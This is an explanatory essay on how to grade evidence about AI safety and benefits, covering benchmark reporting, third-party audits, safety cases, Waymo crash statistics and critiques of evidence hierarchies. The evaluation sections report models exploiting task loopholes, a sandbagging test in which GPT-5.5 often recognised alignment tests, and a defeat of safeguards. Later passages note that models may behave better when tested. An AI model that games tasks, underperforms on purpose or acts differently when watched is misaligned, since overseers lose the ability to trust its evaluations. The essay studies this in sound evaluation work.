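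Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025, which predate STREAM. They chose them partly because the reports were more detailed than most. The table shows each report's highest score for any single test.

| Report | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
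| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and specifying what would have falsified the conclusion. Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard they were applying. To limit the effect of their own judgement, two of them scored most of the tests independently, and the team invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

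The format of a test can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real increase in ability. OpenAI disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

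STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could score well by perfectly documenting a test of ten trivial questions. STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, not uplift studies or red-teaming. It helps someone grading the evidence by supplying the facts behind the rating.

### What outside evaluators can check

A report can follow STREAM and still be wrong, so somebody other than the developer has to check it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Each claim calls for a different "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. A fair comparison uses the same harness, or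 the same fixed set of them, for every model, while a test of the most a model can do uses the harness that suits it best. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance on its cybersecurity tests improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the lower score accurately measured performance at the smaller budget but not the most the model could do.

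OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for problems that could distort a score. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a loophole. Apollo, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to it being blocked. The model still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that the model recognised an alignment test.

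This is sound advice, and most of it would help a grading panel. But it comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing. OpenAI does not discuss who should choose or pay the evaluators, and it leaves open how they should test whether a model tends to misbehave. It also asks them to include a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent, which makes sense if customers will use Codex, provided evaluators remain free to use something stronger.

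An audit of an AI developer covers more than an evaluation of one model. A January 2026 proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine models the company uses only internally, how it protects its information, and how it makes safety decisions.

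The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require more access and longer involvement, up to AAL-4, where verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Under the proposal, every frontier developer would undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced ones would soon move up to AAL-2. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, so a company could fail an AAL-3 audit, and that finding would be more trustworthy than a pass at AAL-1.

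Readers also need to know the conditions under which the auditors worked. Staufer and colleagues have proposed "audit cards" for this purpose, according to McCaslin and colleagues. The cards would record constraints such as limited computing power or access to data, and whether anyone independently reviewed the work. Finding no serious problems is much weaker evidence if auditors had a week and could test the model only with its safeguards on than if they had three months and full access.

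### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who relies on a developer for the next contract has a reason not to upset that developer. Working without a fee only partly solves this, because the developer may still control access to the model, the time available and the scope of the test. For example, when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI chose and supplied the malicious requests. The institute still found a way to defeat the safeguards on all of them, so OpenAI's control over the requests did not prevent a damaging finding.

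In education, organizations other than the developer have funded some evaluations of AI tools. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, J-PAL, 2026) registers a Harvard-led trial of Eedi's tutoring platform. The Learning Engineering Virtual Institute is funding the trial, which is planned to include about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes during the 2026–27 school year. According to *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), the nonprofit Accelerate commissioned independent evaluations of several AI tools in 2025–26 and promised to publish a synopsis of every one, including the disappointing and inconclusive ones. That promise may matter as much as the source of the money, because it rules out releasing only the favorable results.

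Outside funders may not be neutral either. A foundation that has promoted tutoring for years may hope that tutoring works, and a group set up to warn about AI may attract more attention with an alarming result. But these funders don't all want the same result, whereas developers nearly always gain from a favourable one.

Safety audits would probably work best if developers paid a fixed fee into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors. The auditors would publish their findings without needing the developer's approval. The developer could ask them to remove dangerous details or trade secrets, but the auditors would report how much they had removed. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Until such a fund exists, an audit card should at least disclose who chose the auditor, who paid, which requests for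 access the developer refused, and whether the developer could change the report.

### Verifying evidence and grading it

An auditor checks whether the evidence matches the developer's claims. In the Google and Eedi trial, an auditor could inspect the platform's logs, confirm that the random assignment worked, and have someone read the approved messages that nobody reviewed afterwards. If everything was in order, readers could be more confident that the trial's success rates were 66.2% and 60.7%. The interval for the difference would still include zero, and the trial would still have measured success with one question on a related topic.

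A grading panel judges how well the evidence supports the claim, usually assuming that the researchers have reported it honestly. It would notice the wide interval and the surrogate outcome, but probably not missing sessions unless the paper mentioned them.

A study can therefore pass one check and fail the other. An auditor could have confirmed every answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, and the survey would still have been too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low. A panel could give a large randomised trial a high rating without knowing that the developer had run it three times and not disclosed this. For important claims, the auditor should go first and give the panel all the results, including any the developer left out.

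## Claims that harm will not occur

The claim that an AI system will do no serious harm can be hard to grade, even when a panel has all of the developer's test results and an auditor has confirmed them. Each pupil who learns more with an AI tutor adds to the evidence of benefit, whereas evidence of safety consists mostly of harms that did not occur. A test of a thousand uses will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a million. Drug reviewers also have to deal with rare harms, but nobody in a drug trial is trying to cause them. A malicious user of an AI system can reword a request until the safeguards fail, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

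### No evidence of harm, or evidence of no important harm

As with benefits, a finding of no significant harm may mean only that the study was too small. To show that a treatment does no important harm, medical researchers run a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept in return for another advantage, such as a lower price. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

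Suppose a school wants an AI tutor because it saves teachers time, and will accept a drop of up to 0.1 standard deviations in unaided exam scores. Three trials might give the following results.

| Trial | Effect on exam scores (95% interval) | Significant harm? | Rules out a loss above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 (−0.40 to 0.40) | No | No |
| Large | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | No | Yes |
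| Very large | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) | Yes | Yes |

The small trial has the most favorable estimate but gives the school no reassurance. The very large trial shows that the tutor does some harm, but less than the school had decided it could accept. The laboratory trial of novices resembles the small trial because its interval included more than a doubling of their chances.

If the tutor truly makes no difference, researchers need about 1,570 pupils per group for the study to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.1. This figure comes from the earlier sample-size formula, with the margin in place of the effect.

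Some faults in a non-inferiority trial shrink the measured difference between the groups, such as control pupils using chatbots or an exam so easy that everyone does well. These faults help a developer pass the trial, so reviewers of a safety claim should be at least as strict about them as about faults that widen the difference.

Small increases in risk can accumulate when developers compare each new model only with the one before it, as they often do. If each model may be up to 10% more dangerous than its predecessor, five releases that each use the full allowance will end with a model about 1.61 times as dangerous as the original (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though each model passed its comparison. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference point avoids this.

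### What a thousand clean runs can show

For rare events there is a simple way to work out what a clean record rules out. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

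When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, the test result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day.

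| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true value may be zero. A single failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Developers who find a failure will naturally fix it, but they can't then count the other *n* − 1 runs as clean runs of the repaired model, because the repair may have changed how the model handles those prompts too.

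The calculation assumes that test runs are a random sample of real uses, which they rarely are. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 rewordings each of 20 requests, the test may provide little more information than 20 independent runs, which give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. An automated grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

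Testers can set a lower limit on failures by deliberately including more dangerous requests than real users send. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A random sample of 1,000 will probably contain no dangerous requests. If testers instead write 1,000 dangerous requests and the model handles all of them safely, the 0.3% bound applies to the 100 dangerous requests it receives each day. The limit is then 0.3 failures a day, compared with 3,000 when the bound applies to all million requests. This only works if the testers' requests resemble the ones that malicious users will send.

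Malicious users learn from their failures. Even one who doesn't has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts against a model that fails 0.3% of the time. A test of 1,000 runs with no failures can't rule out a failure rate that high, so a model that passes may still be almost certain to fail against an equally persistent user. If that user publishes the prompt that worked, everyone else can start with it, and the original failure rate is no longer a good estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

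### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Driverless cars have few of these problems. They drive on real streets, companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, and there is a long record of how often people crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer.

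The human crash rate is a modeled estimate. Waymo's analysts start with police-reported crashes and total mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. They then adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. All three steps are reasonable, but the two adjustments can change the result substantially.

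In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers (ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

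The agreement between the 81% and 82% estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two teams use very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about five times as high, at 6.71 compared with 1.27. The IIHS researchers did not adjust for unreported crashes and used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busiest streets. The IIHS researchers also excluded Waymo's minor crashes, so their rates for both human drivers and Waymo are lower.

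As a rough check, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 55% below the lower human figure with no allowance for unreported crashes. This comparison understates the reduction, because Waymo's count includes injuries that people never reported to the police. Adding Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes to the human figure makes the reduction 69%. These numbers are approximate because the periods and the mix of cities differ, but they still show a benefit against a much less favourable baseline, though a smaller one than 82%.

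The RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out good practice for such comparisons, above all that both sides should count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. It also advises against reporting miles per crash, because equal gains on that measure can reflect different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter. Waymo's researchers have published an assessment of their methods against the checklist. The checklist's lead author also led the work on Waymo's human benchmarks, but Teoh and colleagues draw on the checklist too. Like STREAM for biology tests, RAVE helps readers see what the analysts did but does not rate the certainty of the answer.

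### Grading the crash record

A GRADE panel might reason as follows about the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in the areas where Waymo currently operates.

| Consideration | What the evidence shows | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Nobody assigned trips at random to people or to Waymo | Starts at low |
| Risk of bias | The company runs the analysis and supplies the mileage, but the crash reports are public and outsiders reach a similar conclusion | No further reduction |
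| Inconsistency | Reductions range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco | None, since all are large |
| Indirectness | Same cities and street types as the claim, although the record pools many software versions | None for this claim |
| Imprecision | About 180 crashes; chance alone gives a ratio between roughly 0.15 and 0.21 | None |
| Publication bias | Companies must report every injury crash | None for Waymo |
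| Large effect | The ratio is well below 0.5 on either team's figures | Up one level |

That gives moderate certainty. Waymo's ratio of 0.18 is also below 0.2, which could justify raising the certainty by two levels, but a slightly lower human benchmark would put the ratio above 0.2, so one level seems safer.

The remaining confounding is less worrying than one might expect. Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars are safer. But Waymo reports that in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven models. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also down 82%. Analysts can't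 adjust for time of day because they have no mileage data broken down that way.

Certainty falls to very low for the broader claim that driverless cars in general are safer than people. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only company in the study that publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage.

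The evidence on some rare types of crash is also inconclusive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found no statistically significant disadvantage in any of 11 types of crash. For the rarest types, this means only that the study found no evidence of harm. The IIHS counted just three crashes with cyclists, and the ratio of 1.19 had an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, too wide to show whether the crash rate was higher or lower. Waymo's larger record has since provided better evidence, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

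### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a policy research organisation, asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

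without a single death to be 95% confident of matching that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, if the rate was similar to the human one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. That would take 275 million miles without a death, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly 275 million miles, mostly while carrying paying passengers. It does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small to show a significant difference.

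Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.022 for human drivers, so their clean record could not have ruled out cars nearly three times as deadly as people. (Their human rate is about twice RAND's, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car.)

Evidence about serious injuries accumulates faster than evidence about deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in which someone was seriously hurt or killed than expected, or about three instead of 58. This is strong evidence, but Waymo counts such a crash only once it has the police report, and with so few crashes, three missing reports of serious injuries would double its rate. It is also only indirect evidence about deaths alone. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided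 every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A panel would probably rate the evidence on deaths low or very low, but still think it quite likely that the cars save lives.

### Failures that the average does not show

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter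 reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because it has too few freeway miles, and a crash count doesn't include a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. The department acted on a near miss, before anyone was hurt. The crash record doesn't determine whether such low-certainty evidence justifies a restriction.

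Even a complete average could hide a problem like this one. Suppose a fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers in a situation that accounts for 1% of human injury crashes. It would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall if it had 92% fewer in all other situations. Waymo's published reductions in injury crashes vary by situation, from 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections to 48% for rear-end crashes.

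Driverless cars that run the same software also share its faults. When a tired driver misreads a road sign, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but these cars may all misread it, as the three on Highway 101 seem to have done. Their failures therefore come in clusters, which violates the rule of three's assumption of independence. Even after hundreds of millions of uneventful miles, a new software version could introduce a fault into every car overnight. A language model with a billion users carries the same risks of shared and sudden faults.

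### Safety cases

Waymo uses a safety case, completed before the cars go out, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It later uses its crash record to check whether the case was right. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long worked this way, because they can't wait until accidents happen to find out whether a design is sound.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon". Evidence consists of checkable facts, such as test scores. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In a traditional case, engineers break the main claim into smaller ones about components and operating conditions until each is small enough to test or prove. An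 aircraft's safety case stays largely fixed after a regulator accepts it, until the design changes.

AI systems don't fit this pattern well. Developers find out what a model can do after training it, whereas engineers specify what an aircraft's control system does. There is often no accepted standard of safe behaviour, so developers argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces, which may never have passed a safety assessment. When a hospital or government department builds on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model after the safety case is complete. The review therefore proposes updating safety cases automatically as new test results arrive, and keeping each validated version in a registry where oversight bodies can compare them.

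A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Somebody then has to answer each defeater or admit that it stands. Developers' published reports lack this part more often than any other.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar demand of dangerous-capability tests. It would require developers to declare every assumption that connects their test results to a conclusion of safety, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. It discusses three main assumptions for an existing model. The testers must have thought of every way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be easier than the real ones, meaning that nobody who fails them could succeed at the real ones by another route. And the testers must have brought out the model's full abilities.

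Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the threat is a person misusing the model. Testers can consult experts on such attackers and give themselves better access than an attacker would have, such as a version of the model without safety training. When the threat is the model acting on its own, they currently see no way to justify the assumptions, because a model might find a route to harm that no expert has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

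Tests meant to give early warning of dangerous future models need further assumptions. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and if reaching the dangerous abilities takes enough additional computing power that someone has time to notice the warning and stop training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large this gap in computing power will be, or be sure that there will be one.

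They would halt high-risk development unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They also believe that some of the assumptions can't be justified for autonomous systems, so their rule would in effect ban developing any system that poses a high risk of this kind, however well it did on the tests. People who reject that conclusion could still accept the requirement to declare assumptions, which is useful whatever a regulator does next.

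### Rating each link

A GRADE panel needs an estimated effect to rate, and for many AI harms there isn't one. A safety case can instead combine test scores, expert opinion and monitoring plans in one argument. But its author is usually the developer, who can choose which evidence to include, while a GRADE panel cannot. There is also no agreed scale for rating how strong each piece of evidence in a safety case is.

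One remedy is to break a safety claim into links and rate the certainty of each one separately. The illustrative ratings below are for a developer that has good tests but has not run a laboratory trial of its own model.

| Link in the argument | Possible evidence | A defeater | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers considered every practical route to the harm | Workshops with biosecurity experts | An attacker finds a route that nobody listed | Low |
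| People who fail the test tasks would fail at the real task | Trials that compare test scores with laboratory work | A novice hires someone with the missing skill | Low |
| Testers saw the model's full abilities | Results with extra training, tools and repeated attempts | The model underperformed on purpose | Moderate |
| The model scored below the danger threshold | The test results | The grader made mistakes | High |
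| The released model is the one they tested | Version records | The developer updated it later | High |

How much readers can rely on the evidence in any row also depends on who checked it and what access they had. AI Assurance Levels describe these two factors.

Confidence falls with each link in such a chain. If five links are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each link would have to be about 99% certain. If the links are not independent, the chance that all five 90% links hold could be as high as 90%, if they always hold or fail together, or as low as 50%, if no two ever fail at the same time.

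The 59% is the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that the model is safe, because a model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the model has an 80% chance of being safe when the argument fails, its overall chance of being safe is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.8, or about 92%. But the 80% needs its own evidence. A second argument is a better source of confidence, for instance that the safeguards would block dangerous requests even if the model could answer them. If two independent arguments each have a 59% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 83%. That chance is lower if both depend on the same assumption, such as that the list of threats is complete.

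A panel could borrow a rule from RoB 2 and rate the whole argument no higher than its weakest link, since GRADE's four levels are not probabilities and can't be multiplied. The biological weapons claim would then be low certainty at best, despite two links rated high. The rule is slightly lenient, because five moderate links make a weaker argument than one, but it is easy to apply and hard to manipulate.

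Rating the links would also show developers where more work would help. If, for illustration, low means a 70% chance of holding, moderate 90% and high 97%, the chance that all five links above hold is about 41%. Running another 100,000 test prompts can improve only the fourth link, and raising that link to certainty would bring the total to 43%. Raising the first link from low to moderate would bring it to 53%.

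## Objections to ranking evidence by study design

GRADE initially rates evidence from randomised trials as high and evidence from observational studies as low, and the education tiers depend almost entirely on study design. Philosophers, economists and education researchers have objected to such rankings for more than twenty years. Some of their objections refute a rigid ranking but do little to weaken GRADE. Others are stronger when applied to AI than to drugs.

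### What randomisation balances

*What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), by the philosopher John Worrall, rejects the common claim that random assignment controls for every difference between two groups, including differences nobody has thought of. Groups balance out over endless repetitions, but researchers run a trial only once. Because the list of possible differences has no end, the groups may well differ in something that matters. If 20 unrelated traits affect exam scores, two random groups of pupils have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of differing significantly, at the 5% level, in at least one of them.

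Worrall accepts one argument for randomisation, that it stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. He thinks other methods can prevent this just as well, so he would give carefully controlled non-randomised studies much more credit. He also doubts that such studies routinely exaggerate treatment effects. Two comparisons published in 2000 found that well-designed observational studies gave much the same estimates as randomised trials on the same topics.

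The statistician Stephen Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, replies that a valid trial doesn't need balanced groups. Suppose someone bets that a red die and a black die will add up to 10. Three of the 36 combinations do, so the chance is 1/12. If the red die lands first in plain view, the chance becomes either zero or 1/6. If it lands under a cup, the chance is still 1/12, even though the die can't be showing its average of 3.5. Hidden differences between pupils are like the die under the cup. Nobody knows what they are in this particular trial, but the confidence interval already allows for them. Researchers can adjust for differences they can see, such as better earlier marks in one group.

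Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the result of a trial as

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \bar{\beta}_1 + (\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0)$$

The left side is the difference in average outcomes. On the right, the first term is the average effect on the people treated, and the bracket is the net difference due to everything else. Only the net difference has to be small, so it doesn't matter how many traits contribute to it. In the imaginary trial with 200 pupils in each group, the net difference would typically be about 0.1 standard deviations, or half the measured effect, which is why the interval was so wide. Worrall is right that a single trial's result can be far from the true effect, but the interval shows by how much, as Senn argues.

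Worrall's most troubling example concerns newborn babies with a lung condition that killed more than 80% of them. In the late 1970s doctors in Michigan began using ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and fewer than 20% of the babies they treated died. The doctors believed ECMO worked but felt they had to run a trial because colleagues would not accept a comparison with past patients. One baby had the conventional treatment and died, while 11 had ECMO and lived. Critics were not convinced by a trial with only one control patient. In a further trial, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and all nine on ECMO lived.

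If the earlier record was good enough, those deaths were needless. But the later trial also shows a weakness in that record. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, while the old death rate implied about eight deaths. Care may have improved, or these babies may have been less ill. ECMO did save lives, but the comparison with past patients probably exaggerated how many.

Few AI products have effects on that scale. When a tutor might add 0.2 standard deviations, an unnoticed difference in motivation could explain the entire gain, so randomisation is worth the trouble. It is less useful for comparing two models on a benchmark. Senn points out that doctors can rarely match patients in advance because patients arrive one at a time. Testers have every benchmark question before they start and can give all of them to both models, which is better than assigning each question to one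 model at random. The lack of randomisation is therefore no reason to start such a comparison's rating at low, though a self-chosen baseline may be.

### Why a result may not travel

A trial can show that a tutor worked in the schools that tested it. Nancy Cartwright has argued for years that a school elsewhere needs a different kind of knowledge, about what made it work. Deaton and Cartwright call the conditions a treatment depends on support factors. In their model, the outcome for pupil *i* is

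$$Y_i = \theta(w_i)\,T_i + \sum_j \gamma_j x_{ij}$$

where *T* is 1 for pupils with the tutor and 0 for the rest, *w* stands for the support factors, *θ* turns them into the size of the tutor's effect on that pupil, and the sum covers all other causes of the score. Suppose the tutor adds 0.3 standard deviations if a teacher checks the pupil's work and nothing otherwise. In a trial where teachers check the work of 80% of pupils, the average gain is 0.24. In a district where they check 20%, it is 0.06. Running a larger trial in the first district would not reveal this.

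Class sizes are the standard example in education. In a large randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s, pupils did better in small classes. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it needed thousands of extra teachers and rooms, and many of the teachers it hired were not fully qualified. The gains were disappointing. Even programmes that usually work vary greatly in their effects. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how much school attendance rises when governments pay families on conditions such as sending their children to school. All but four show the expected increase, but the full set ranges from −8 to +38 percentage points.

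Repeating a trial helps less than one might hope. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, until one morning he wrings its neck. After 300 safe mornings, the rule of three would put the daily risk below 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the chicken doesn't know that the farmer is raising it to be killed. A model that behaves well in thousands of tests poses a similar problem if its behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

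Results from observational studies and laboratory experiments are also hard to apply in new settings, so none of this is a reason to prefer those designs to RCTs. Deaton and Cartwright write that they are "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them". GRADE reviewers already consider this problem under indirectness, but they can only lower the rating, and a school needs a new estimate of the effect. Researchers testing AI products should therefore record the likely support factors, such as whether teachers checked the work and whether pupils could get answers elsewhere, and report how the effect varied with them.

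### What a ranking throws away

Stegenga (2013) argues in *Down with the Hierarchies* that medicine should stop ranking evidence by study design altogether. An ideal trial may be better than an ideal observational study, but reviewers have only real studies, which can fall short of the ideal. In one set of 107 trials of a single treatment, 85% did not make clear whether the researchers had concealed the group assignments.

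Stegenga's example of a bad trial is RECORD, which GlaxoSmithKline ran to show that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone was safe. The trial counted every hospital stay or death from any cardiovascular cause, including many that had nothing to do with the drug. Suppose a drug raises heart attacks from 10 to 15 per 1,000 patients, and the trial also counts 90 unrelated hospital stays per 1,000 in both groups. The totals are 105 with the drug and 100 without it, so a 50% increase in heart attacks looks like a 5% increase in events. RECORD also enrolled unusually healthy people, who had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial. An AI developer could dilute a safety score in the same way by mixing a few dangerous requests with thousands of harmless ones.

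Stegenga also argues that the best study design depends on the claim being tested. Researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, and most serious harms from medicines emerge only after approval, through reports and observational studies. A ranking that puts trials first for every question therefore puts the most useful evidence of harm near the bottom. With AI too, researchers may learn more about a danger from a report of one real incident than from a large trial in which nothing went wrong.

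Stegenga argues that even GRADE loses information. If three studies score 90, 88 and 30 out of 100, ranking them first, second and third discards the size of the gaps between them. GRADE also limits how much each fault can count, usually to one or two levels. Stegenga prefers detailed scoring tools, some with as many as 35 items, whose designers can give each item the weight it deserves.

But Stegenga himself has shown that people using the same tool often disagree about a study, and that different tools often give the same study different ratings. Designers choose different weights, and there may be no way to prove one set right. More detail therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer, and a score of 71 out of 100 can look far more exact than it is.

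The strength of these objections also depends on what a ranking means. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, finds that GRADE seems to treat some designs as typically stronger, which allows a good observational study to outrank a bad trial. Stegenga replies that a system with so many exceptions is no longer a hierarchy. That may be so, but then his remaining objection is a smaller one, about GRADE's starting ratings and the size of its adjustments. But Blunt, in *5 years*, finds that rigid rankings persist in medical school courses, journal policies and funders' criteria. The federal education tiers are another example, and Stegenga's objections apply much more strongly to them than to GRADE.

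Blunt makes a better criticism of GRADE itself, that it leaves out how much a treatment's effects vary between people and why. A panel can be certain of an average effect that hardly anyone experiences. The label "high certainty" would then be accurate but of little use to a teacher with thirty different pupils.

### Knowing how something works

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires both a correlation between the cause and the effect and a mechanism that explains it. Supporters have developed EBM+, a version of evidence-based medicine that gives studies of mechanisms the same standing as trials. *Mechanistic evidence* (Illari, 2011) separates several versions of the thesis, according to which mechanism one needs evidence of and how much evidence is enough, and defends only the weaker ones. A version that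 required knowing how a treatment works would be too strict, because doctors knew that aspirin relieved headaches long before anyone knew how.

The covid-19 pandemic made the disagreement public. A 2023 Cochrane review of randomised trials found no clear reduction in respiratory infections from surgical masks and rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty. Many people took this to mean that masks don't work, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief issued a clarification. A year later, a review led by Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, added laboratory and other evidence on how masks work and concluded that the case for masks was strong and consistent.

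Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, list reasons the trials might have missed a benefit. Most measured only whether the wearer fell ill, not whether the mask protected other people. Some treated advice to wear a mask as equivalent to wearing one. The team plans to combine trials and mechanistic studies in a new kind of review that uses Bayesian methods to estimate how confident people should be that masks work.

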